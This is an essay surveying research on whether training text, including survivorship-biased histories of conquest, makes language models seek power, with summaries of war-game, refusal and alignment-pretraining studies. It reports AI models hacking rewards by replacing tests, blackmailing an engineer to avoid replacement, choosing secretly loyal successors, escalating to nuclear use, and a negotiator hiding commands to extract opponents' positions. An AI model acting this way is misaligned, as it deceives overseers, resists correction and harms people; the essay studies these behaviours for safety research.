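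Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this with seven invented chatbots, each with a different task. They further trained (fine-tuned) existing models on descriptions of the chatbots. When they repeated a single wording of each description many times, the models almost never behaved like the chatbots. When they paraphrased each description in 300 ways, the models often succeeded, and larger models did better. Some models could combine two facts. After reading that a company called Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, they answered in German.

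If pretraining works in a similar way, exact copies of a king's proclamation may only teach a model to recite it, while historians' retellings, which remain after developers remove duplicates, could affect how the model behaves.

Berglund and colleagues also gave models conflicting descriptions from two sources, and the models learned to favor the more reliable source. A model might likewise learn to give more weight to a political scientist's table of coups than to a saga. But the experiment tested only whether models could recall the right description, not whether they acted on it.

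### Documents about cheating

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which is closer to a value than a harmless habit like answering in German. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a program may replace the test that checks the program with one that always passes.

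The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, generated two sets of documents about the company's model Claude. The first set described Claude as often hacking its rewards, and the second described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. The largest model hacked its rewards in 4.7 percent of test tasks before training on the documents. The rate rose to 9.1 percent after training on the first set and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the second. A model from the Haiku series changed in the same way, but two smaller models each responded to only one of the sets.

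Realistic post-training removed the worst effects. Haiku models no longer replaced the tests more often than before, and nearly all the added deception disappeared. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained. In a further experiment, the researchers took models that showed almost no interest in rewards after post-training and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. Afterward, the models that had earlier read about a cheating Claude reasoned about maximizing reward much more than the others did. Text may therefore leave an effect that ordinary tests miss until later training brings it out.

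Whether a text presents an action as good or bad can also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic in which models that learned to hack their rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The wider misbehavior disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character. By analogy, a model that learned to grab resources in one narrow task might generalize differently depending on whether its training texts present seizing power as villainy or patriotism.

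### Pretraining on good and bad AI

Hu and colleagues trained models on their documents after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion during midtraining, a stage that uses higher-quality text.

They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one of which is misaligned. The misaligned action goes against what the developers want but would help an AI with almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

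One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI, which flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining text. Two more models learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In these documents, an AI faced a situation like one in the questions, made either the misaligned or the aligned choice, and had reasons for rejecting the other.

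The team wrote these documents for 2,671 of the questions. It held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The figures after post-training are for models that received no instruction about how an assistant should behave.

| Text about AI in training | Covered questions, base model | Covered questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, base model | Held-out questions, after post-training |
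|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 60% | 38% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

Adding examples of good behavior had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. Adding misaligned examples throughout training had a small effect on the covered questions and none on the held-out ones.

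A model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. The 45 percent for ordinary web text is close to that, so it is weak evidence that such text makes a model inclined to seek power. The 67 percent for the model that read about misaligned AI only in midtraining is stronger evidence that text can make misaligned choices more likely. That model read only about a tenth as many of the synthetic documents as the one that had them throughout training, but it read them near the end, when text tends to have more influence.

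Post-training consisted of about 2.2 million example conversations, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The model with aligned examples remained the best, though its rate rose from 9 to 13 percent. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, not with AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

The model given text about misaligned AI throughout its training made slightly more misaligned choices than the baseline before post-training. Afterward it made fewer, at 27 percent against 35, and it also did better than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may give a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can target. They did not test this explanation, and they trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance.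 The models given the same kind of text late in training still made more misaligned choices than the baseline after post-training.

If the explanation is right, a model that has read about tyrants could be easier to train not to behave like one. It would also mean that a text's effect on the base model isn't enough to predict its effect on the finished assistant.

Later training can also partly undo post-training. A summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the forum LessWrong reports that after further training on harmless material, models moved back toward the rates they had before post-training. Models whose training data had included negative text about AI got worse, and those given only positive text got better.

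Two smaller results suggest that the documents had a narrow effect. The aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and callousness on a personality test, but hardly changed its scores on broader traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences. The team also rewrote old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a kind and loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than documents that matched the questions, perhaps because most of their words went to plot and scenery, or because a model of this size could not generalize from the events of a novel to a decision about its own shutdown.

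### Do the results hold in other models?

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reused the documents on a much more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, compares three versions of the model: one trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, one on the same number about misaligned AI, and one on neither set. The researchers then trained all three to reason through mathematics, programming and other problems, without any safety training.

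On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the same order as in Tice and colleagues' results, but with smaller differences. On more realistic conversations, the version trained on text about aligned AI and the one trained on text about misaligned AI usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. All three averaged about the same on tests in which the model acted as an agent. In one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on text about misaligned AI did best.

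The most important evidence against a broad effect is that the differences faded without any safety training to remove them. Ordinary training in reasoning may therefore be enough to weaken what a model picked up from stories. But the documents made up only about 340 million tokens, and OpenAI notes that adding text earlier or using a different kind might work better.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on text about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to think and behave. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the training lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was written to be about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model,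 the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues' stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, which may be why the stories worked better than the rewritten novels. However, the team's models were also more capable, and the researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter.

Euronews (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov and colleagues offer some support for this. In a related test, a Claude model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as if it were relying on a general idea of how AIs behave. But good stories can improve a model's behavior whatever made it bad. To confirm the cause, researchers would have to pretrain a comparable model without the hostile text and test it.

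In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10 percent of their pretraining documents, including all those that a program had classed as harmful, and left the original text unchanged. Each comment judged the passage by a written set of values, in the voice of an assistant. They trained their largest models, which had 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens, and the comments made up about half a percent of those tokens.

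Models trained on the comments throughout pretraining later ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas that their training had not covered. Models trained without the comments, or with them only at the end, prioritized learning and creativity. The models with early comments also chose the risky, misaligned action less often. Compared with models that got the comments only at the end, they chose it less often by about 4 percentage points at the smaller model size and 19 at the larger.

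These models were trained on the same accounts of events as the others, so a different record of what succeeds can't explain the change in their values. A historian's verdict on a conqueror might similarly affect a model's values, even in a book that reports every battle's outcome correctly. But a special marker, which historians' opinions lack, tied the comments to the assistant, and the benefits shrank when post-training used answers in a different style.

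Minder and colleagues found that values changed only when the comments came early, but Tice and colleagues found large changes from documents added late. The two teams used different kinds of text and different tests, so the best time to add text may depend on what the text is meant to teach.

### What reward models inherit

The tools that developers use in post-training can carry over preferences from pretraining. One example is a reward model, which scores answers so that training can reinforce the best ones. Developers typically make one by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

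In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing instead, and had each reward model score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as an answer.

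The researchers then compared the rankings of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "skills", are about achieving one's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friends", are about relationships. As answers to the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models ranked answers for the worst thing.

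The effect sizes were medium, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) between 0.40 and 0.43. With two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61 percent of the time. Even the Llama-based models did not favor agency words overall. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

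Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models underneath, including the versions that had been through pretraining only. To find the words that separated Llama from Gemma most clearly, they gave each word the score

½ (*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*),

where *p* is the probability that Gemma gives the word as an answer and *q* is the probability that Llama gives it. The first part keeps very rare words from dominating the result. For example, a word with a probability of 10 percent in Gemma and 50 percent in Llama scores about 0.48. A word that is ten times as likely in Llama, but has a probability of only 0.01 percent there, scores about 0.0001. When they compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" had the highest score of all and "Love" had nearly the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that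 they tested.

To rule out differences in post-training, they built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. It largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model with an even stronger preference for communion words, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

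Christian and colleagues cite a parallel 2026 study by Murthy and others that traced how models trade off competing values during post-training. The study also found that differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing.

None of this identifies the text responsible. Llama and Gemma learned from different corpora, but their developers also used different designs and training methods. A leaning toward "freedom" could come from the websites the developers chose, the weight they gave each one, or something other than the text.

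Agency also differs from domination. People who seek freedom are often trying to escape domination, as the rebels in Saint-Domingue were. A violinist can practice for success without threatening anyone, and a dictator may talk constantly about love and family. A preference for agency words could go with ambition, independence or resistance to authority, and the test can't distinguish between them.

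A second word list was closer to the topic of domination because it included words about authority. Llama-based reward models ranked these words higher than Gemma-based models did, both when the question was about the greatest thing and when it was about the worst thing, so the result doesn't show that the Llama-based models valued authority more.

### Would stories of human conquerors have the same effect?

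The experiments on documents mostly used text about AI systems, and the reward models differed in their preference for general words. Accounts of conquerors could affect a model's conduct in the same way only if the model applied to itself what it reads about people.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a reason to think that text read in training might change a model's values and conduct. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of these, the assistant. As evidence, they point out that assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. For example, a Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside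 a model that appear when it processes text about people who flatter others or keep secrets. When they strengthened these patterns, the assistant began to flatter or keep secrets too.

Kutasov and colleagues found that lessons about human problems can affect an AI's own conduct. They trained Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. In tests where the AI itself faced a dilemma, its rate of serious misconduct fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. This offers some support for the idea that reading about powerful people could affect a model's conduct, but the training conversations showed an assistant giving its own opinion, which a biography of Genghis Khan does not.

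An assistant may also have little in common with a conqueror. Marks and colleagues suggest that each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give the answer in that example. Patiently explaining tax forms and correcting essays is more typical of a librarian than a warlord. If people described in histories influence the assistant at all, advisers and ministers may influence it more than the rulers they served, though some of those advisers helped plan conquests.

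When a model does draw on villains, it may be more likely to draw on AI villains than human ones. Marks and colleagues started a Claude model's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that its goal was making paperclips. This comes from a well-known story about an AI that takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. However, this is only one example, and the user had asked about AI assistants, which may have influenced the reply.

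The amount of text and its similarity to the test questions could matter too. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents throughout training, as much text as 20,000 books the length of Thucydides' history. The documents described situations almost identical to those in many of the test questions. A modern corpus may well contain that much writing about conquest, but little of it describes a choice like an AI's decision about whether to accept shutdown.

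Any effect of accounts of conquest would also have to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues found that the strongest effects in their study did not, and OpenAI found that differences faded even without safety training. Pretraining may also affect how far misalignment from later training spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with artificial tasks that each had a correct and a misaligned version. Models first learned from mixtures of both versions, then were trained on the misaligned version of one task. A larger share of misaligned data in pretraining made the misalignment spread further to other tasks when the tasks were hard, but made little difference when they were easy. For hard tasks, a measure of spread relative to the effect on the original task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

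These experiments varied what an AI chose or what kind of AI it was, while survivorship bias changes how often people who made a choice appear to succeed. This is the biggest gap between the two. A document in which an AI seizes control and is then shut down still describes a misaligned AI, even though the AI fails. None of the experiments tested whether a model would be more likely to seek power if the power-seekers in its training text usually succeeded.

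Researchers could test whether missing failures affect a model's conduct by applying Tice and colleagues' method to accounts of people who try to seize power by force. Two sets of documents would have the same plotters, methods and tone, but 20 percent of the attempts would succeed in one set and 70 percent in the other. If a model trained on the second set both gave higher estimates of success and made more misaligned choices on the questions about AI than a model trained on the first, that would be the first direct evidence that missing failures can affect conduct. A matching pair of document sets about elections would show whether the effect was specific to force or extended to other routes to power.

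## How do models act when power is at stake?

Nobody has published that experiment, but researchers have put existing models in charge of imaginary countries, asked them for advice on nuclear crises, and sent them requests from people who want power. A model can act aggressively in these tests for many reasons besides a belief that force works.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

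Each turn, both players chose from 30 actions without seeing each other's choice. The actions ran from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each had a number that the models could not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, a model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention, which it did not have to follow. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen.

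At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 percent. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
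| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser nuclear action to the top of the scale. Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when it faced a deadline. In scenarios without one, it used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against the other models. When the game ended on a fixed turn, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of the time.

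Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, the smallest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model picked a concession in about 650 choices, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes became less violent, but the mildest action any of them chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times.

### Why did no model give way?

Payne suggests two explanations. Training may have constrained the models unevenly, so that they can learn to escalate but not to capitulate. Or the models may reason that any concession would be disastrous for a leader's reputation, whatever the military position. In one game, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve."

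The scenarios already contained much the same message. In one, looking weak would make allies defect to the rival, and in another, whichever side struck first would probably survive and dominate. The scoring also favored escalation, since the side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A player who made a concession while the other side attacked would therefore lose territory. Because Payne's rules made force effective in this game, a model could escalate without overestimating how well force worked.

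Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of them. The success rates of real uprisings and coups don't show whether that figure is realistic for nuclear threats.

The models' predictions allow a rough check on the claim about winners' texts. A model that overrates force should expect its opponents to give way, and so predict milder moves than they make. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by an average of 43 points on the hidden scale, but it was the most restrained player when there was no deadline. Gemini overestimated its opponents by 55 points, and Claude, which escalated heavily with or without a deadline, was off by only 6. The aggression of Claude and Gemini therefore doesn't seem to come from expecting opponents to back down. However, the models were predicting simultaneous moves, not responses to a threat.

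Payne suggests that models may treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable because much of the Cold War strategy writing in their training text did. He also mentions survivorship bias, but applies it to the human taboo on nuclear weapons, which may look stronger than it is because no crisis between great powers has yet led to nuclear use. A model could draw a related false lesson from the same record. Having read about many nuclear threats, none of which led to nuclear war, it might conclude that making such threats is fairly safe.

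### An older explanation from the literature

Two years earlier, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) raised the possibility that scholarly writing makes models aggressive. The researchers ran simulations in which eight countries, all controlled by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. They tested five models that were current in 2023. All five escalated at the start, even when no conflict was under way, and none significantly de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

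Rivera and colleagues note that research on international relations seems to deal mostly with how countries escalate and much less with how they de-escalate. They hypothesize that models trained on this research may have picked up a bias toward escalation, which future experiments could test.

Their hypothesis differs from survivorship bias, because texts can overrepresent escalation without misrepresenting how often it succeeds. A model might still escalate more often simply because crises usually escalate in the texts it has read. Many of those texts are about disasters, such as the outbreak of war in 1914.

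One of the five models, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained on human feedback. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, compared with at most about 0.2 percent for any other model. It once justified a nuclear attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." These results suggest that pretraining alone can leave a model far more violent than the finished assistant. But a model choosing at random from the 27 actions would pick each one about 4 percent of the time, so some of the violence may have come from confusion.

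### Advice on single decisions

Models recommend nuclear weapons much less often when they answer separate questions than when they play through a long game. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. In those 76, the model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

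In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These figures are closer to Payne's than they seem, because he counted games rather than individual choices, and each game contained about 31 choices on average. If every choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). A chance of about 9 percent per choice would produce Payne's 95 percent. The models he tested were still more aggressive than those in the benchmark, but by a smaller factor than 95 to 2.

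The share of nuclear answers depended heavily on which country the model advised. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, although the situations were otherwise identical. The models may have been drawing on what they had read about each country. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A model can learn facts like this about who makes nuclear threats without learning whether the threats succeed.

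In another set of scenarios, the models advised countries on whether to pursue nuclear weapons, and they recommended against it at least 99 percent of the time. A model that always sought power for its country would be unlikely to give this advice. The same models were much less cooperative about arms control, and GLM and Gemini rejected agreements about 70 percent of the time.

Jensen and colleagues warn that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs of an escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether models recommend nuclear threats more often than experts would.

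### How do people play the same game?

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams to play a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams of players in the same game.

Of the 21 actions in the game, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Where the models differed from the experts, they were sometimes less aggressive. The simulated teams were more likely to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets automatically.

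GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese ships more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. These models are now old. Payne's simulation had no human players, so nobody knows whether people would have made concessions under his rules.

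### Helping other people gain power

Assistants more often face questions about power from ordinary users. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help in shifting power. The requests covered settings such as work, government and family life, and mentioned no illegal or harmful method. It also included requests that shift no power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

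| Type of request | Who gains or loses power | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains, nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Someone else loses, the user does not gain | 14.5% |
| Power grab | The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Comparison requests | Nobody gains or loses | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most and self-empowerment least among the three types that shift power. On average, their refusal rate for power grabs was about 6 percentage points higher than the rates for the other two types combined. They refused 14 percent of requests to take power from one person and 41 percent of requests to take it from a whole society.

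Martorell and colleagues then varied the nationality of the user and of the person who would lose power. The models were more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse. When nobody would lose power, they favored American users. The researchers found no overall bias for or against China, though models resisted helping Chinese users take power from people in neutral countries and in countries allied with China. American and Chinese models had similar biases. The effects were small, and in direct comparisons of the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates differed by less than 2 percentage points. If the models had simply learned to side with the strongest country, they would not be most reluctant to help its citizens take power from others.

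These refusals measure what a model is willing to help with. A model may refuse to help with a power grab because it expects the attempt to succeed and do harm. The requests also don't specify a method, so the results can't be used to distinguish domination from cooperative ways of gaining power. In these requests the user would gain power, whereas in Tice and colleagues' questions the AI would.

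### Warm and dominant negotiators

A negotiation has a measurable result, so it can show whether dominance helps a negotiator. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini negotiators, which played about 120,000 rounds against each other. In one scenario, they haggled over the price of a chair. The others, between a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance.

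Warm negotiators reached more deals. In the scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points and created more value for the two sides combined. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm negotiators earned less than cold ones. In those same negotiations, dominant negotiators earned more than submissive ones but created less value overall.

In an invented example, a warm negotiator closes 80 of 100 deals for an average of 50 points, and a cold one closes 60 of 100 for an average of 55. The cold negotiator averages more per completed deal, but the warm one earns more in total, 4,000 points against 3,300. Anyone who studied only the completed deals would conclude that warmth is a handicap, which is survivorship bias. Business memoirs and news reports describe far more completed deals than failed talks, so a model could learn the same wrong lesson from them.

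Vaccaro and colleagues also describe a negotiator that hid commands in its messages to make opponents reveal their positions. It claimed more value than any other negotiator but ranked in the bottom 4 percent for opponent satisfaction. The best all-round negotiator prepared thoroughly before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked near the top for its own gains and opponent satisfaction.

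People chose these styles, so the competition shows what worked for AI negotiators, not what a model would do by default. Dominance here meant assertive bargaining, which is much milder than coercion. The warm instructions may also have been better in other ways, since nobody assigned the styles at random.

### What else could make a model play aggressively?

Instructions can make a model act aggressively even if it has no belief about how often force succeeds. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advises a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game against a country that has none. According to the prompt, the nuclear country's leaders expect to win, launching brings immediate victory, and the enemy cannot retaliate. The prompt does not mention civilians. With the English prompt, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even in a version where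 its country was certain to win without launching.

In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 percent of the time. When Touchent added an instruction for the model to write out its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Two other Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in some situations when the prompt was in Japanese, but five models nearly always launched in any language.

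Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries associations from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral duty or the deaths of millions, although almost none of the models' reasoning mentioned Hiroshima by name. Post-training may also differ between languages, so the source of the effect is uncertain. If the effect does come from the corpus, it comes from text about the harm force causes rather than text about force failing, because the rules guaranteed that the strike would succeed. The restraint was also limited, since in the Japanese answers that Touchent reproduces in full, the Claude models that decline to launch choose full-scale conventional war.

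The framing of the scenario also matters, as GPT-5.2's response to deadlines shows, though adding a few sentences can have a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues wrote that a country's survival was at stake and suggested a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points, but most models' answers changed little.

Role-play could also contribute. Payne described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. He argues that these roles did not determine the results, because each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. The roles therefore can't be the main reason the models differed, but they may still have made all three more aggressive.

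The effect of genre is harder to separate from the effect of the corpus. A story about a nuclear standoff would be short and dull if one leader made a concession early, so a model that continues such a story may avoid concessions for the sake of the plot. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. This framing may also discourage concessions, because giving up territory out of kindness is bad play in most board games.

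Reinforcement learning could teach a model to seek power even if its corpus contained nothing about conquerors. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) builds on mathematical results showing that most possible reward rules give an agent a reason to gain power or avoid shutdown, and argues that this is also likely to hold for trained agents under certain assumptions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a milder example, in which a chatbot has an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics. Developers also reward newer models for solving problems, and rarely for giving up. This might explain why no model in Payne's games conceded, but nobody has tested it.

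Training on human ratings seems to make models more restrained. Payne thinks it had this effect on GPT-5.2, and the most violent model in Rivera and colleagues' study was the one that hadn't been trained this way.

If a skewed corpus causes aggression by making force look more successful, the model should overestimate how likely force is to succeed. Researchers should therefore ask the model for that likelihood in crises whose rules don't determine the outcome, and record its estimates alongside its actions. They could then test each rival explanation by changing one factor at a time.

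| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would favor it over a skewed corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Remove the deadline and the warnings about looking weak | Models make concessions, although their estimates stay the same |
| Role-play | Remove the leader's personality, or ask the model for its own advice | Aggression falls, although the estimates stay the same |
| Genre | Present the same choices as a war game, a diplomatic report and a dispute between companies | Models are aggressive only in the war game, with similar estimates in all three |
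| Instructions | Replace the order to win with an order to protect the population | Models stop launching, although their estimates stay the same |
| Rewards for winning | Test the same model before and after reinforcement learning | Concessions disappear only after reinforcement learning |

If the estimates turned out to be higher in the war game, the genre experiment would need a second step. War stories may be the ones that leave out failures, so genre and survivorship bias would both predict higher estimates. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the training experiment proposed earlier with war stories instead of accounts of plotters.

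## Can models allow for failures that were never written down?

A model trained on a skewed corpus won't necessarily be skewed. Historians and statisticians know that many failures left no record, and they adjust their conclusions to allow for this. Language models are trained on much of what these people wrote, so they might make the same adjustment.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model trained to predict text can infer what the likely author believes and wants, because these affect what the author writes next. For example, anyone predicting a defeated general's memoir does better by expecting him to blame somebody else. A model that has learned this could discount the general's version when a user asks why the campaign failed. Its corpus probably also contains research on failed firms, counts of failed uprisings and many retellings of Wald's bombers.

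But pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next words, even when those words are misleading. A model that understands a royal chronicler better will therefore reproduce his omissions more faithfully. Knowing how to correct for missing failures improves its predictions only when the author corrected for them too, as a political scientist writing about coups might.

### Knowing about a bias and correcting for it

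Models do not always act on what they detect about a writer. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read messages from people who wanted either recognition or an evaluation. A simple classifier could use this activity to tell the two intentions apart in every model, but three of the models did not act on the difference by default. Such a model might criticize the code of someone who only wanted to show off a finished project.

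Models may also trust people's motives too much. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how models and people judged a whistleblower. The models attributed the whistleblower's actions more to duty and concern for others, and less to self-interest and intent to harm, than people did. A model with this bias might accept Augustus's claim that he raised an army to free the republic. However, the study used human opinion as its baseline, and the people may have been too cynical.

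A model can also notice a problem and still fail to act on it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on questions in which an obvious detail suggests the wrong answer. For example, walking to a car wash seems sensible if it is very close, but the car has to get there too. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases, and most models did so in well under 30 percent. Even when they had noticed that something was wrong, two models went along with the request more than 80 percent of the time. Similarly, a model might define survivorship bias correctly when asked and still recommend a strategy because several famous conquerors used it.

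### The 2024 test of survivorship bias

The survivorship test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* gives a model figures for both successes and failures, or for successes only. It has 1,000 versions, all about business decisions. In an invented example, 93 percent of successful product launches had a detailed plan, and so did 92 percent of failed ones. A model given both figures should answer that planning hardly matters, and one given only the 93 percent should answer that it needs the figure for failed launches.

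Ratings of importance run from 1 to 7. In its usual form, the bias score is

(rating with one figure − rating with both figures) / the larger of the two ratings.

A model that answers 6 with one figure and 2 with both scores 0.67. The highest possible score is 6/7, or about 0.86.

The 20 models averaged 0.41. Of the 30 biases in the study, only one had a clearly higher average, the habit of asking for information that could not change the decision. GPT-4o scored 0.79, close to the maximum, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.01. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the score rose with size, from 0.39 for the smallest to 0.73 and 0.82 for the two larger ones.

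These scores do not prove that larger models reason worse. A model gets a high score only if it gives a low rating when it sees both figures, which requires recognizing that they are nearly the same. A model that answers 6 both times scores zero, although it has misjudged both cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have done this, but the published averages do not give the two ratings separately. The scale also had no option for "can't tell".

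All of these models are now old, and no survivorship test of models released in 2026 appears to have come out. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a later study of cognitive biases, found average susceptibility ranging from 17.8 to 57.3 percent. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, and more detailed prompts often helped. Newer models might therefore do better on the survivorship test, especially if the prompt describes how the data came about.

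### Do newer models expect too much success?

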